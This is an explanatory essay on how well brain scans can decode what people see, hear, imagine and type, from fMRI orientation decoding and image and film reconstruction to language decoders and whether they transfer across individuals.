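A voxel that is almost useless alone can contribute to an accurate decoder. Suppose a program has to choose between two equally likely angles using one voxel. The voxel's sensitivity, d′, is the difference between its average responses to the two angles, divided by the standard deviation of its noise. If the noise follows a bell curve, the program does best by choosing the angle whose average response is closer to the one measured. It is then right with probability Φ(d′/2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For a voxel with d′ =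 0.2, this is Φ(0.1), or 54 per cent, only slightly better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

The program can add up the responses of 100 such voxels, reversing the sign of those that respond more to the second angle so that all the differences point the same way. In units of one voxel's noise, the differences add up to 100 × 0.2 = 20. If the noise is independent across voxels, much of it cancels out, and the standard deviation of the total is only √100 = 10. The combined d′ is therefore 20/10 = 2, and the program is right with probability Φ(1), or 84 per cent.

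Real voxels do worse because they share some of their noise. Suppose that, after the sign changes, the noise in every pair of voxels has a correlation of 0.1. The variance of the total is then 100 + 100 × 99 × 0.1 = 1,090, so the standard deviation is about 33 instead of 10. The combined d′ falls to 0.6 and accuracy to 62 per cent. Adding more voxels hardly helps, since d′ cannot exceed 0.2/√0.1, or about 0.63.

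Shared noise harms decoding when it looks like a change of angle. If a breath raises the signal in every voxel equally, subtracting the signal of the voxels that respond more to one angle from that of the voxels that respond more to the other removes the noise. In *Orientation Decoding Depends on Maps, Not Columns*, Freeman, Brouwer and colleagues (2011) thought that noise in nearby voxels was probably correlated, but they had too few scans to estimate the correlations. They expected that a decoder that accounted for them would have been more accurate.

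Haynes and Rees's results show both the benefit of pooling voxels and its limits. Decoding from their best single voxel was right about 60 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.5. Twenty equally good, independent voxels would raise accuracy to 87 per cent, and fifty would raise it to 96. The actual decoder levelled off at around 80 per cent between 20 and 50 voxels. One likely reason is that the voxels shared noise. Another is that Haynes and Rees added the best voxels first, so each new one had less to contribute.

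The physical argument therefore required the cells in every voxel to balance exactly, a stronger premise than it seemed to need. With an exact balance, d′ would be zero and pooling would achieve nothing. A rough balance would not hide the angle, because even a slight imbalance adds up over many voxels.

### Columns or a coarse map?

Kamitani and Tong suggested that slight irregularities in the columns caused the imbalance. One voxel may happen to include more cells that respond to vertical edges, and its neighbour more that respond to horizontal ones. Uneven blood vessels could have a similar effect. They simulated 100,000 columns measured by 100 large voxels, which shifted slightly between trials to mimic head movement. The decoder did poorly with perfectly regular columns, but with slightly irregular ones it did about as well as with real brains. If this explanation is right, fMRI can pick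 up traces of structures much smaller than a voxel.

Freeman and colleagues proposed a simpler source. V1 contains a map of the visual field, and they found a broad pattern of preferred angles that follows this map. Voxels respond slightly more to lines that point towards the centre of gaze, like the spokes of a wheel. For places above or below the centre, those lines are vertical, and for places to the left or right, they are horizontal. This pattern extends across V1, so a scanner can detect it without resolving any columns.

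To test whether decoding depended on the spoke pattern, they scanned three people viewing 16 angles. Their decoder identified the angle 54 per cent of the time, compared with about 6 per cent for guessing. They then measured which part of the visual field each voxel represented, and removed from its responses whatever the spoke pattern predicted. Accuracy fell to 20 per cent, about what they expected given that the removal was imperfect. When they instead removed a randomly chosen component of the same form, accuracy was 43 per cent. They could also still decode the angle after averaging voxels that represented similar directions from the centre of gaze, which should blur out any effect of individual columns. They added that a decoder relying on columns should fail on another day, when the voxels would not line up with the columns in quite the same way.

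Other researchers found evidence of finer detail. Alink, Krugliak and colleagues (2013), in *fMRI orientation decoding in V1 does not require global maps*, disputed that decoding needs a pattern across the whole area. Alink, Walther and colleagues (2017), in *Local opposite orientation preferences in V1*, then reported that voxels with opposite preferences are intermingled within a small patch of V1 and that either set is enough to decode the angle, which a smooth map cannot fully explain.

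The edge of the picture also mattered. Experimenters usually show gratings inside a ring, and the image contains a mix of angles and stripe widths where the stripes meet the ring's border. Roth, Heeger and Merriam (2018), in *Stimulus vignetting and orientation selectivity in human visual cortex*, simulated voxels whose total response had no built-in preference for any angle, and the spoke pattern still appeared. They then scanned people looking at gratings that faded in and out in rings or in wedges. Changing from rings to wedges rotated the voxels' preferred angles by 90 degrees. A decoder trained on one version scored below chance on the other, but worked again once the team rotated its labels by 90 degrees. Edges alone do not explain Kamitani and Tong's plaid result, because the edges were the same whichever grating people attended to. However, attention may have strengthened the response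 to one grating's edges.

Edges do not fully explain the coarse map, however. Roth, Kay and Merriam (2022), in *Natural scene sampling reveals reliable coarse-scale orientation tuning in human V1*, used scans of eight people who each viewed at least 9,000 photographs in a more powerful scanner, with voxels of 1.8 millimetres. After correcting for edges, they still found a map resembling spokes, and wrote that this settled a long-standing debate. The effect is small. Averaged over all voxels, a model that included preferred angles predicted responses no better than one without them, and it did better only where the signal was clearest.

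The physical argument was that fMRI cannot show which angle a person sees because it cannot resolve columns. If Freeman and colleagues are right, fMRI indeed cannot resolve columns, but it can still show the angle because the scanner picks up that information from another source. Whichever side of the dispute is right, fMRI at ordinary resolution can detect orientation. But researchers who took orientation decoding as evidence about columns may have been measuring something else, much as a decoder for film genres might be picking up visual energy.

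### From gratings to photographs and films

These decoders could only choose among the angles they were trained on. *Identifying natural images from human brain activity* (Kay, Naselaris and colleagues, 2008) used an encoding model to recognise pictures the volunteer had not been shown before. An encoding model predicts brain activity from a picture instead of the reverse. Two of the researchers looked at 1,750 photographs in the scanner. The team then estimated how strongly each voxel responded to contrast at each place in the picture, at each angle and for coarse or fine detail.

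The two participants then looked at 120 new photographs. The program predicted the brain activity that each photograph should produce and chose the one whose prediction best matched the scan. Using the average of 13 viewings, it was right for 92 per cent of the photographs with one participant and 72 per cent with the other. Using a single viewing, it was right for 51 and 32 per cent.

With a longer list of 1,000 candidates, accuracy for the better volunteer fell only to 82 per cent. Kay and colleagues extrapolated that accuracy would stay above 10 per cent for a list of about 200 billion images, though nobody has tested that. The encoding model was essential to these results. When the team instead found the training photograph that had produced the most similar scan, then chose the new photograph that looked most like it, they identified no more than 6 per cent of the photographs.

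To reconstruct a picture without a list, Gallant's group used Bayes' theorem. They multiplied the probability of the scan given the picture, which the encoding model supplies, by the prior, which is how likely the picture was before the scan. The result is proportional to the probability of the picture given the scan. Gallant Lab's *Bayesian reconstruction of natural images from human brain activity* describes the group's 2009 study as the first successful reconstruction of natural images and as an illustration of how much the prior matters.

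Just as scans had seemed too coarse in space to show columns, they seemed too coarse in time to follow films, which can change several times a second. According to Berkeley Science Review's *Decoding the mind's eye* (2013), researchers had traditionally thought the blood's response too slow to model for video. But an encoding model can predict the slow, blurred response that a clip should produce, and a program can compare that prediction with the scan without having to undo the blur.

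In 2011, Shinji Nishimoto, Gallant and their co-workers used a model of how the visual cortex responds to motion to approximate the video people were watching from their brain activity. *"Reading Minds" with fMRI* (Hughes, 2011) reports that the three people scanned were again researchers on the project. After hours of training clips, they watched new ones, and the program searched about 5,000 hours of other YouTube video for footage whose predicted brain activity best matched theirs. Popular Science reported that the results captured the general flow of motion, shapes and colours but not details such as faces. An elephant walking through a desert came out as a blotchy mass of roughly the right shape. Hughes called the program "more of a sophisticated matching machine" because it could not create its own footage.

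Later programs can create pictures from brain activity. Kamitani Lab describes its current method, which Kamitani, Tanaka and Shirakawa reviewed in 2025, as translation followed by generation. A translator converts brain activity into the internal code of an artificial neural network, and a generator turns that code into an image. The laboratory has extended the method to visual illusions, where what people see differs from what is on the screen, and in 2025 to sounds. A generator can produce a sharp, plausible picture from very little information, so a sharp image may reflect the generator's prior assumptions about images more than the brain activity.

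### Dreams and imagined pictures

Kay and colleagues already hoped in 2008 that a general decoder might "perhaps even" reach dreams and imagery. Gallant wrote more firmly that researchers who could measure brain activity well and model the brain accurately should "in principle" be able to decode what people see in dreams, memories and mental images. Popular Science traced the sentence to a supplement to the 2008 paper, while Hughes found it on the website for the film study. Gallant Lab's *Brain decoding FAQ* (2026) repeats the claim almost unchanged, on the grounds that neuroscientists generally assume all mental processes have a concrete basis in the brain, an assumption Wittgenstein questioned. It adds that accuracy will depend on how closely dreaming and imagining resemble ordinary seeing.

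Many people were less hopeful. "Whenever I tell anyone we can do this," Gallant told Popular Science about the film reconstructions, "they say there's no way." Horikawa, Miyawaki and Kamitani wrote in *Visualizing Mind from Human Brain Activity* that people often assume the mind cannot be made visible, even in principle, because only its owner has access to it. The film team itself thought that reading other people's thoughts and intentions was decades away, according to Yam in *Breakthrough Could Enable Others to Watch Your Dreams and Memories*.

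Gallant's claim has held up so far. *Neural Decoding of Visual Imagery During Sleep* (Horikawa, Tamaki and colleagues, 2013), the dream study that Wenzel cited, started from the hypothesis that dreaming of something produces activity in the visual cortex similar to seeing it. The study predicted some of what people dreamed, which is far from playing back a dream as a film but refutes the view that only the dreamer has access to a dream. Gallant's claim was also safe to make, because a single success supports it and anyone can blame a failure on poor measurements or a poor model.

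The neuroscientist Marco Iacoboni of UCLA made the riskier prediction. He told Hughes that the film study was "quite a feat" computationally, but that the idea of reading minds with machine learning was "clearly destined to fail". One of his reasons was that brains do not work like algorithms. That is an objection to treating the decoder as a theory of the brain, but the decoder can still reconstruct a film. His other reason was that a picture leaves out what the person is thinking about it. Someone who pictures a house might want to buy it, be remembering a lover, or be going there for dinner, and even a perfect image of the house would not show which.

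## Could a brain scan recover the meaning of continuous language?

By 2011 Gallant's group had reconstructed films from fMRI scans, even though the blood response that fMRI measures is slow. That slowness is a bigger problem for language. One moment of a film usually looks much like the next, so a blur of several seconds still resembles the scene, but neighbouring words are seldom alike, and a single fMRI image reflects 20 or more of them.

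The case against decoding continuous speech was that nobody could unmix those traces. This is correct for a single voxel, because its response is roughly the sum of some twenty contributions, which can't be recovered from the sum alone. But a scan provides thousands of these sums, from voxels that respond differently to different words, and each word affects several images in a row. Without noise, that could be enough to separate the words. Real scans are noisy, so only an experiment could show how much a decoder would recover.

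### Climbing a tree to reach the moon

Martha Farah, who directed the Center for Neuroscience and Society at the University of Pennsylvania, publicly expressed her doubts on 21 August 2019. She was commenting on advances that included a 2016 Berkeley study, which Huth led before he moved to Texas. His team scanned seven people while they listened to stories from *The Moth Radio Hour* and mapped where the brain responds to the meanings of words. According to the Dana Foundation's *fMRI* (2019), Farah admired the study because the maps were similar across people but, in the article's paraphrase, thought such advances unlikely to culminate in decoding complex linguistic thought. She compared the approach to setting out for the moon by climbing a tree. You make progress for a while, she said, "but the strategy will fail long before your goal is reached."

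Farah called success unlikely but did not rule it out, and she was judging a strategy. The article gives no reason for her judgment beyond the comparison, so it is unclear whether she thought the obstacle was the slowness of the blood response, the size of voxels or the complexity of thought.

Huth, whose team released its results as a preprint in September 2022, remembers stronger scepticism. Van Deelen, in *Researchers Report Decoding Thoughts from fMRI Data*, quotes him as saying that any cognitive neuroscientist asked about the idea twenty years earlier "would have laughed". He may be right, but a recollection is weaker evidence than a dated forecast. He names no one, so we can't check what the sceptics would have ruled out, or why. People also tend to remember past opinion in the light of what happened later, and a researcher who has just succeeded has some interest in remembering that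 everyone thought the task was hopeless. Huth also told Freeman (2023), in *Decoder generates language from non-invasive brain scans*, that the team was "kind of shocked" at how well it worked, which is better evidence that the result was unexpected.

### How the decoder works

The decoder came out of the line of research that Farah was judging. In *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings*, Tang, LeBel and colleagues (2023) scanned three volunteers while each listened to 16 hours of podcasts and radio stories over 15 sessions.

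The team used GPT-1, a language model from 2018, to turn the stories into numbers that reflect meaning. Its activations at each word depend on the preceding words, so "bank" gets different numbers after "river" than after "savings". The team then fitted an encoding model to each volunteer, as Kay and colleagues had done for photographs, but using meanings instead of edges and contrast. As with the films, the program predicts the response to a string of words and compares it with the scan, without having to separate the scan's mixed signals.

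The program can't compare every possible string, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^80 strings of 20 words. GPT-1 reduces the number by proposing only words that plausibly come next. If it proposed ten each time, there would be 10^20 strings, still too many to compare. So the program uses a beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the best strings so far and drops the rest. With 100 strings in the beam and ten continuations for each, it makes 1,000 comparisons per word, or 20,000 for the whole passage.

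To illustrate one step with made-up numbers, suppose the program uses two voxels, with recorded responses of 0.9 and 0.2, and the beam can hold two strings.

| Candidate | Predicted responses | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| she can't drive | 0.8 and 0.3 | 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 |
| she can't park | 0.7 and 0.4 | 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08 |
| she can't swim | 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.36 + 0.25 = 0.61 |

The program drops "she can't swim" and uses the language model to continue the other two strings. It keeps more than one because the next few images will also contain evidence about these words, and they may fit "park" better than "drive". The program can therefore make some use of the blood's slow response, which continues for seconds after a word has passed.

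In Scientific American's *A Brain Scanner Combined with an AI Language Model*, Martin Schrimpf, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne who did not take part in the study, said that earlier attempts to decode brain activity with AI models had stalled. He credited the new success to GPT-1, a much more accurate model of the language system. GPT-1 had been out for a year when Farah made her forecast.

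### One sentence and the text around it

In one of the test stories, the narrator says "i don't have my driver's license yet". The decoder produced "she has not even started to learn to drive yet" from the third volunteer's scans.

The usual measure of a transcript's accuracy is its word error rate, the smallest number of word replacements, insertions and deletions needed to turn one text into the other, divided by the number of words in the original. The original here has seven words and the decoded version ten, and the only word they share is "yet". Matching them takes six replacements and three insertions, so the word error rate is 9/7, or 129 per cent. An empty transcript would have scored better, at 100 per cent, even though anyone who read the decoded sentence would know roughly what the narrator had said.

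The average for the three volunteers was 92 to 94 per cent, according to Science News' *Neuroscientists decoded people's thoughts using brain scans*. Because this measure treats paraphrases as errors, the team also scored how close the decoded text came in meaning. The decoder did better than chance on that test at 72 to 82 per cent of the time points in the stories. A passage counts as a success if it is closer to the original than chance would explain, even if most of the details are wrong, so these percentages are not the share of the meaning recovered.

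The driver's licence is one of the decoder's best results. Tang and colleagues printed long stretches of the same story beside the text decoded from each of the three brains, and the quality varies greatly. When the narrator says that she and the stranger both went to college, the text from all three brains includes a college or university within the same ten seconds. When the two women get their cigarettes lit, one decoder produces a puff of smoke from a pipe, and another produces a man filling a needle with blood. The narrator says "cigarette" or "cigarettes" ten times in the first six and a half minutes, and none of the three decoders ever produces the word. They do much better with the situation, which involves someone running away, a woman crying, a neighbourhood at night and a couple shouting at each other.

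The decoder also can't recover the names of people and places, and it often confuses pronouns, as when it changed the narrator's "I" to "she". "It doesn't know who is doing what to whom," Huth said at a press briefing. The researchers don't know why. Part of the reason may be that the signal blurs several seconds together, which preserves concepts better than their order, and "he hit her" and "she hit him" contain nearly the same concepts.

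Meaning may survive the blur in a brain scan because it changes more slowly than words do. A story can describe the same quarrel for a minute, over 150 words. Information about meaning is also found in many parts of the brain. According to the NIH summary, either of two large regions, one towards the back of the brain and one at the front, was enough to reproduce most of the word sequences decoded from the whole brain.

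"We can't recover the exact words with this approach," Huth told Freeman, because the scans always blend words together. More scanning may not help much. Tang and colleagues found that each additional training session improved the decoder less than the one before, and they used a simulation to check that the way they divided the sessions had not caused this pattern. The pessimists were wrong that fMRI cannot recover the meaning of continuous speech, but their narrower claim that it cannot produce a transcript still stands.

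### Imagined stories, silent films and refusals

The volunteers in these tests were hearing someone else's words, whereas Farah's forecast was about thought. In the closest test of that forecast, the volunteers silently told themselves one-minute stories they had rehearsed. The decoder, trained only on heard speech, was less accurate here but still better than chance. The researchers could tell from its output which of five stories a volunteer was imagining. They only had to pick from a short list, but the decoder did not have that list and had to produce the text itself.

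The volunteers also watched short animated films with the sound off. The decoder's descriptions of what happened in them matched the audio descriptions written for blind viewers more closely than expected by chance. Huth found this more surprising than the results for imagined speech, and concluded that the team was decoding "something that is deeper than language".

The film result is strong evidence that the decoder responds to meaning rather than sounds, but weaker evidence that anyone has decoded *linguistic* thought. The decoder works even when the stimulus contains no words, and it cannot tell who did what to whom, so it may be detecting the situation a person has in mind rather than the sentence she is forming about it.

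Volunteers could also defeat the decoder by naming animals, doing arithmetic or telling themselves a different story while the recorded one played. Its output then no longer matched the story they were hearing. So the decoder follows what a person attends to, which is closer to reading thoughts than reading sounds would be. It needs the person's cooperation in the scanner, and also during hours of training, because a decoder built for one volunteer failed on another.

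Farah's forecast has been partly refuted. Less than four years after she made it, the strategy she doubted had turned silently imagined stories into text that roughly matched them. But the stories were short and rehearsed, and the text lost most of the grammar that makes linguistic thought complex.

### Typing sentences in a magnetic scanner

MEG and EEG don't rely on slow changes in blood flow, as fMRI does, so they might recover the exact words that fMRI blurs. *Scientists at Meta decode typed sentences from brain activity* (Dolan, 2026) describes the most successful attempt, Brain2Qwerty, which Meta AI and its partners published in Nature Neuroscience in 2026. The team recruited 35 skilled touch typists in Spain. Each volunteer read a Spanish sentence of five to eight words, waited a second and a half, and then typed it from memory without seeing the letters appear. Twenty wore an EEG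 cap and twenty sat in an MEG scanner, including five who did both. The steel springs in ordinary keyboards disturb the magnetic recording, so the team built a keyboard with silver springs.

For each keystroke, the program takes half a second of brain activity, starting 200 milliseconds before the key goes down. One network predicts the letter from that window, a second revises the predictions using the whole sentence, and a statistical model of Spanish spelling corrects the result. The study's preprint, *Brain-to-Text Decoding* (Lévy, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), shows the output of each stage for a sentence meaning "the benefit outweighs the risks". The first network produced "EL GEFEDISIO SUIERA NOA RIESTII", the second "EL GENEFICON CUPERA LOS RIESGOO", and the spelling model "EL BENEFICIO SUPERA LOS RIESGOS", which is correct.

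The program got 29 per cent of characters wrong on average with MEG, and 18 per cent for the best participant. With EEG the error rate was 65 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants*. Even the best EEG output is seldom readable. In one of the better examples, only the last two words of "the processor executes the instruction" were intact.

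The program mostly decodes finger movements. When it got a letter wrong, it tended to choose a key close to the right one, and when Lévy and colleagues sorted the first network's internal patterns into two groups, the groups matched the left and right hands. Keystroke timing alone can't account for the accuracy. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) replaced the MEG data with artificial signals that kept only the alignment with the keys. Accuracy, with every character counted equally, fell from 35 per cent to 7, when guessing would give about 3.

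Brain2Qwerty is therefore good evidence that exact text can be recovered with sensors outside the skull while a person is typing it. It has little bearing on Farah's forecast, because even Wittgenstein, who doubted that anything in the brain corresponded to thought, accepted that the brain sends impulses to the hand.

With a character error rate of 29 per cent, a five-letter word would come out right only 18 per cent of the time (0.71^5) if errors fell at random. For the second version, which Meta released in June 2026, the team counted wrong words. In *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings*, Zhang, Levy and colleagues (2026) recorded nine people for ten hours each as they typed a total of 22,000 English sentences. The new program works from a continuous recording and no longer needs the timing of each keystroke. It got 39 per cent of words wrong on average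 and 22 per cent for the best participant, for whom about half the sentences had at most one wrong word.

The final stage is now a large language model, fine-tuned to turn noisy guesses into sentences. It makes the words and meaning more accurate overall, but sometimes produces fluent sentences with the wrong meaning. When one participant typed "cars are not allowed on this road", the program produced "had she not fallen down the stairs". Without the language model, the program got more words wrong (55 per cent) but fewer characters (28 per cent, compared with 31 per cent with the model).

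More training data still reduces errors. According to *Text Without Typing*, the first stage got about 50 per cent of characters wrong with 20 hours of data and about 25 per cent with 90 hours. The error fell by roughly 11 or 12 percentage points each time the data doubled, so 180 hours would bring it down to about 13 or 14 per cent if the trend continued. The trend must flatten eventually, because the error can't fall below zero, but nobody knows at what point. Implants already get fewer than 2 per cent of typed words wrong, and Brain2Qwerty does not yet run in real time. It has also been tested only on healthy people who actually moved their fingers, which the patients who need it most cannot do.

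The Decoder compares the 39 per cent with the fMRI study's 92 to 94 per cent. This is misleading because the volunteers in one experiment were sending commands to their fingers, while those in the other were lying still and listening.

### Words heard and words read

MEG has done much less well when people only listen. In *The Semantic Bottleneck*, Landau, Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026) used more than 62 hours of recordings from one person listening to Sherlock Holmes stories. They reasoned, much as the fMRI results suggest, that meaning should be easier to recover than words because it changes slowly and involves much of the brain. Their program converts the MEG signal for a whole sentence into a list of numbers representing the sentence's meaning, then turns those numbers into text.

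The program scored 0.830 on a scale of similarity in meaning that runs up to 1. It scored 0.819 when given noise instead of brain activity, so the brain data improved the output only very slightly. Without the noise control, a reader might have mistaken 0.830 for a strong result. The word error rate was 193 per cent, meaning that correcting the text would take nearly twice as many changes as the original had words.

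Programs do better when they have a list to choose from. d'Ascoli and colleagues placed the right word among their top ten guesses from a list of 250 up to 37 per cent of the time, compared with about 4 per cent by chance. They found reading easier to decode than listening. *Technical Report MEG2text* (2026) describes a benchmark from November 2026 in which the program is still given the moment each word began and has to rank 50 candidates. *Brain-CLIPLM*, a 2026 study of EEG, extracts a few keywords from the recording and uses a language model to build a sentence around them, rather than decoding whole sentences directly.

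Silent reading is especially interesting because it resembles inner speech, the voice in which people talk to themselves. In *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (Marquardt, Alchanat and Jain, 2026), one participant wearing only 19 electrodes read about 240,000 words of Sherlock Holmes, one word at a time, over 49 hours. The researchers randomly changed each word's font, size, colour and spacing so that the decoding program could not simply learn what the word looked like on screen.

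The program ranked the words from a pool of 512 presentations. The researchers then shuffled the EEG recordings within the same passage and ranked again, because a program that merely favoured common words or recognised the topic would also do well. In the simplest version, the right word was in the top ten 7.5 percentage points more often with the real recordings than with the shuffled ones. A more elaborate version gained 7.8 points, but 2.7 of those came from information about each word's position in the passage rather than from the EEG. The remaining gain is small but reliable. In the simplest version, the gain doubled from 5 to 10 points as the training data increased tenfold.

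The program may still be detecting the shapes of words instead of their meanings. When the researchers left out the four electrodes nearest the visual areas, about two-thirds of the gain remained, but electrical activity from those areas spreads through the head to the other electrodes too. Marquardt and colleagues say a better test would be whether a program trained on reading also works on listening, but they have not yet run it.

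### The missing transcript

Nobody has transcribed spontaneous inner speech from outside the skull, and this is the pessimists' strongest surviving argument. Marquardt and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Csaky and colleagues that used just five words. A program identified the word a person was silently reading 30 to 40 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. With either EEG or MEG, the program did no better than guessing when the person only imagined the words.

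They also argue that the ideal training data for such a decoder "cannot exist". To train it, researchers would need recordings of someone's inner monologue and a transcript of what the person was thinking at each moment, but producing that transcript would require the mind-reading machine they are trying to build. Asking the person afterwards doesn't solve this, because she may truthfully report that she thought "I like bananas" but be unable to say whether the thought came 400 or 1,500 milliseconds earlier, and EEG signals change within tens of milliseconds.

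This circularity only prevents researchers from training a decoder directly on spontaneous thought. Tang's team avoided it by training on heard stories and testing on imagined ones whose text they knew. Implants offer another way around it. Marquardt and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Kunz and colleagues used electrodes in the motor cortex to decode imagined sentences in real time, from a vocabulary of 125,000 words. A patient with such an implant could in principle also wear an EEG cap, and the implant would then supply the timed transcript that the cap's decoder needs. Whether the signal at the scalp is strong enough to learn from is a separate, physical question.

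## Is every brain's code private to its owner?

The language decoder of 2023 worked only for the person whose scans had trained it. Horgan had expected such a limit in 2004 because of what several neuroscientists argued. They said that experience shapes the brain and no two people have the same experiences, so each brain must have its own code, which keeps changing as the person has new experiences. On this view, a dictionary of one person's code would be useless for anyone else and would soon be out of date even for that person.

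### Four versions of the forecast

Bruce McNaughton had the most direct evidence, from recordings with as many as 50 electrodes per rat in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory. Once a rat had learned a maze, its neurons fired in the same pattern on every run. But the same maze produced a different pattern in another rat, and even in the first rat the pattern changed if someone moved the maze to a different room. Human memories are surely more complex and variable, so McNaughton expected that even the imperfect single-person dictionary he thought possible would need constant revision and would not work for anyone else.

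Walter Freeman of Berkeley thought all humans share a "universal mode of operation", but even identical twins have different histories and therefore different memories and perceptions. He expected simple devices to succeed, such as implants that let paralysed people send basic commands to a computer. He suspected that the complexity and diversity of brains ruled out mind reading, and thought this would also apply to any intelligent machine with a neural code like ours.

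Miguel Nicolelis, who worked on neural prostheses at Duke University, was more cautious. He expected scientists to learn enough about how the brain works to improve prostheses greatly. He thought only our most meaningful thoughts and memories might stay out of reach, because each person's brain stores them in a private code. "There will always be some mystery," he said, a claim that no experiment could refute. Horgan drew the more testable conclusion that, if Nicolelis was right, brain chips would never let anyone hold a "mental telephone" conversation with a friend just by thinking about talking.

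In a 1969 book, José Delgado of Yale made the narrowest claim. He allowed that scientists might one day use a person's brain activity to identify the piece of music she was hearing. But he argued that no conceivable technology would detect all the memories, emotions and meanings that the music aroused in her, because these come from "the experiential history of each individual". In Horgan's example, a pop song that sounds stale to one listener reminds another of his wedding.

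The four men made as many as three separate claims: that a decoder built for one person cannot work on another, that the code changes over time, and that personal memories and associations cannot be read. The argument from life history best supports the last claim. People who have lived different lives will have different memories, but they may still represent a dog or a wedding in the same way, just as two people can write entirely different diaries in English.

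McNaughton's rats are better evidence for private codes because their codes differed even when the maze was the same, although different codes can still be translated into each other.

### Translating one brain into another

Suppose Anna has spent many hours in a scanner and has a working decoder, while Ben has not. For simplicity, each has only two voxels. Both watch a clip of a dog and a clip of a car.

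| Clip | Anna's two voxels | Ben's two voxels |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 4 and 0 | 1 and 3 |
| Car | 0 and 4 | 3 and 1 |

Anna's decoder has learned that her first voxel responds to animals and her second to vehicles. If someone feeds it Ben's response to the dog, it sees more activity in the second voxel and answers "vehicle". But the two clips are enough to work out a converter from Ben's brain to Anna's:

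- Anna's first voxel = 1.5 × Ben's second − 0.5 × Ben's first
- Anna's second voxel = 1.5 × Ben's first − 0.5 × Ben's second

For the dog, this gives 4.5 − 0.5 = 4 and 1.5 − 1.5 = 0, which is Anna's own response. Later Ben sees a horse pulling a cart, though nobody has recorded his response to horses or carts before. His voxels respond with 2 and 2, which the converter turns into 2 and 2 for Anna, and her decoder outputs something that is part animal and part vehicle.

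The method works only if the patterns in one brain relate to each other in the same way as the patterns in the other. If Ben's response to a horse and cart had nothing to do with his responses to animals and vehicles, the converted pattern would be meaningless. Successful alignment is therefore evidence that the two brains share a structure beyond the clips used to align them.

Jerry Tang and Alexander Huth, who had built the 2023 decoder with colleagues, tried this with language in *Semantic decoding across participants and stimulus modalities* (2024). They scanned three people and decoded each one's brain activity using the other two as references. The references had listened to ten hours of stories. The team used 70 minutes of either stories or silent films to align the third person's brain activity with the references', then decoded a new story that the third person heard. On a measure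 of similarity in meaning, the output scored 9.2 standard deviations above chance with story alignment and 8.3 with film alignment, compared with 15.3 for a decoder trained on ten hours of the person's own data.

The pair published a fuller version in Current Biology in 2025. According to *Improved Brain Decoder Holds Promise for Communication in People With Aphasia* (Airhart, 2025), a new user needs about an hour in the scanner watching short silent films, compared with 16 hours of listening for the original decoder. Live Science's *AI 'brain decoder' can read a person's thoughts* gives an example from a story whose speaker says she is a waitress at an ice cream parlour and knows that this isn't where she wants to be. The transferred decoder's output left out the ice cream parlour but kept her dislike of the work, describing a boring job and then adding "I had to take orders and I did not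 like them".

The new user still has to cooperate, and everyone tested was healthy. But Tang and Huth point out that someone who agrees to be scanned while watching cartoons may not realise that the recordings can be used to decode the stories she hears.

*Rapid cortical mapping with cross-participant encoding models* (Tang and Huth, 2026) uses the same method to predict a new person's brain activity instead of decoding it. An hour of film with one scan every two seconds gives 1,800 measurements, while the converter draws on 10,000 voxels from each reference brain. Many different converters would fit so little data, so the method penalises large weights. In tests with four participants, models transferred from other people predicted a person's responses better than models trained on the same small amount of that person's own data. The transferred models also improved with more reference people,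 which would be hard to explain if every brain had a private code.

Image decoders also transfer between people. *Through their eyes* aligned several people's scans to one person's brain using 952 pictures that all of them had seen, then ran everyone's scans through that person's decoder. *Many Brains, One Geometry* (Khajehnejad, Tronti and colleagues, 2026) trained a single model on eight collections of scans from 77 people. For the eight participants on whom the researchers could compare methods, the shared model placed the right picture in its top ten 35 per cent of the time, compared with 27 and 21 per cent for two kinds of decoder built for individual participants.

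That model was given the identity of each person scanned. The team also trained versions without this information and tested them on collections left out of training. Adding more training data from other collections raised accuracy by as much as 92 per cent, but this is a relative gain, which could mean a rise from 1 per cent to only 1.92 per cent. *ZEBRA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports stronger results for new people. Its program separates the part of a scan that reflects the person from the part that reflects the picture, and reconstructs images for new people without any extra scans. On several measures it did about as well as models fully tuned to the individual.

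McNaughton's statement that a dictionary would not work for anyone else is therefore wrong for pictures people see and for the gist of stories they hear. But it is only partly refuted, because he was talking about memories and his evidence came from the hippocampus, whereas Tang and Huth's converters rely on the cortex. Martha Farah was more accurate in a 2019 interview with the Dana Foundation. Although she doubted that brain scans would ever decode complex thought, she said that our brains "use similar codes for representing meaning", so researchers would not have to start from scratch with each person.

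Individual differences still matter. *Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants* (2025) found that collecting a lot of data from each person was more effective than scanning more people, at least with eight participants and 13.5 hours of data from each.

### Imagined words in new people

Transfer is much harder when people only imagine words and the recording comes from outside the skull. For *Zero-Shot Imagined Speech Decoding via Imagined-to-Listened MEG Mapping*, Maghsoudi and Shamma (2026) recruited 17 musicians, because musicians can keep time in their heads. Each memorised two melodies by Bach and two excerpts from *A Visit from St. Nicholas*. In the MEG scanner they sometimes heard a 27-second piece and sometimes imagined it, with a visual metronome to keep them on the beat.

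One program learned to convert the brain signal from imagining a piece into the signal from hearing it. Another learned to match the signals from heard poetry to a list of 76 words. The team tested each participant with programs trained only on other people's data. The right word ranked higher than chance for every participant, though the results were well below those for words people heard.

The evidence is weaker than it sounds because everyone imagined the same two excerpts to the same beat, and every test word had also appeared in training. A program that could tell how far through an excerpt someone was would have a good chance of guessing the word. Maghsoudi and Shamma compared their word rankings with random ones, which does not rule this out. Their result does suggest that brain activity while imagining a poem is partly shared across people, but the shared part could be the timing.

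EEG decoders have transferred even less well from one person to another. In *Cross-subject decoding of imagined speech from scalp EEG*, Adeika and Osuagwu (2026) trained a decoder on each participant in three public collections of recordings and tested it on every other participant in the same collection. None of the 482 ordered pairs did reliably better than chance, even after the participants' data were aligned. Yang and colleagues cite a similar comparison of five methods, which scored 26 to 30 per cent within a person and no more than about 20 per cent, the rate expected from guessing, on someone new.

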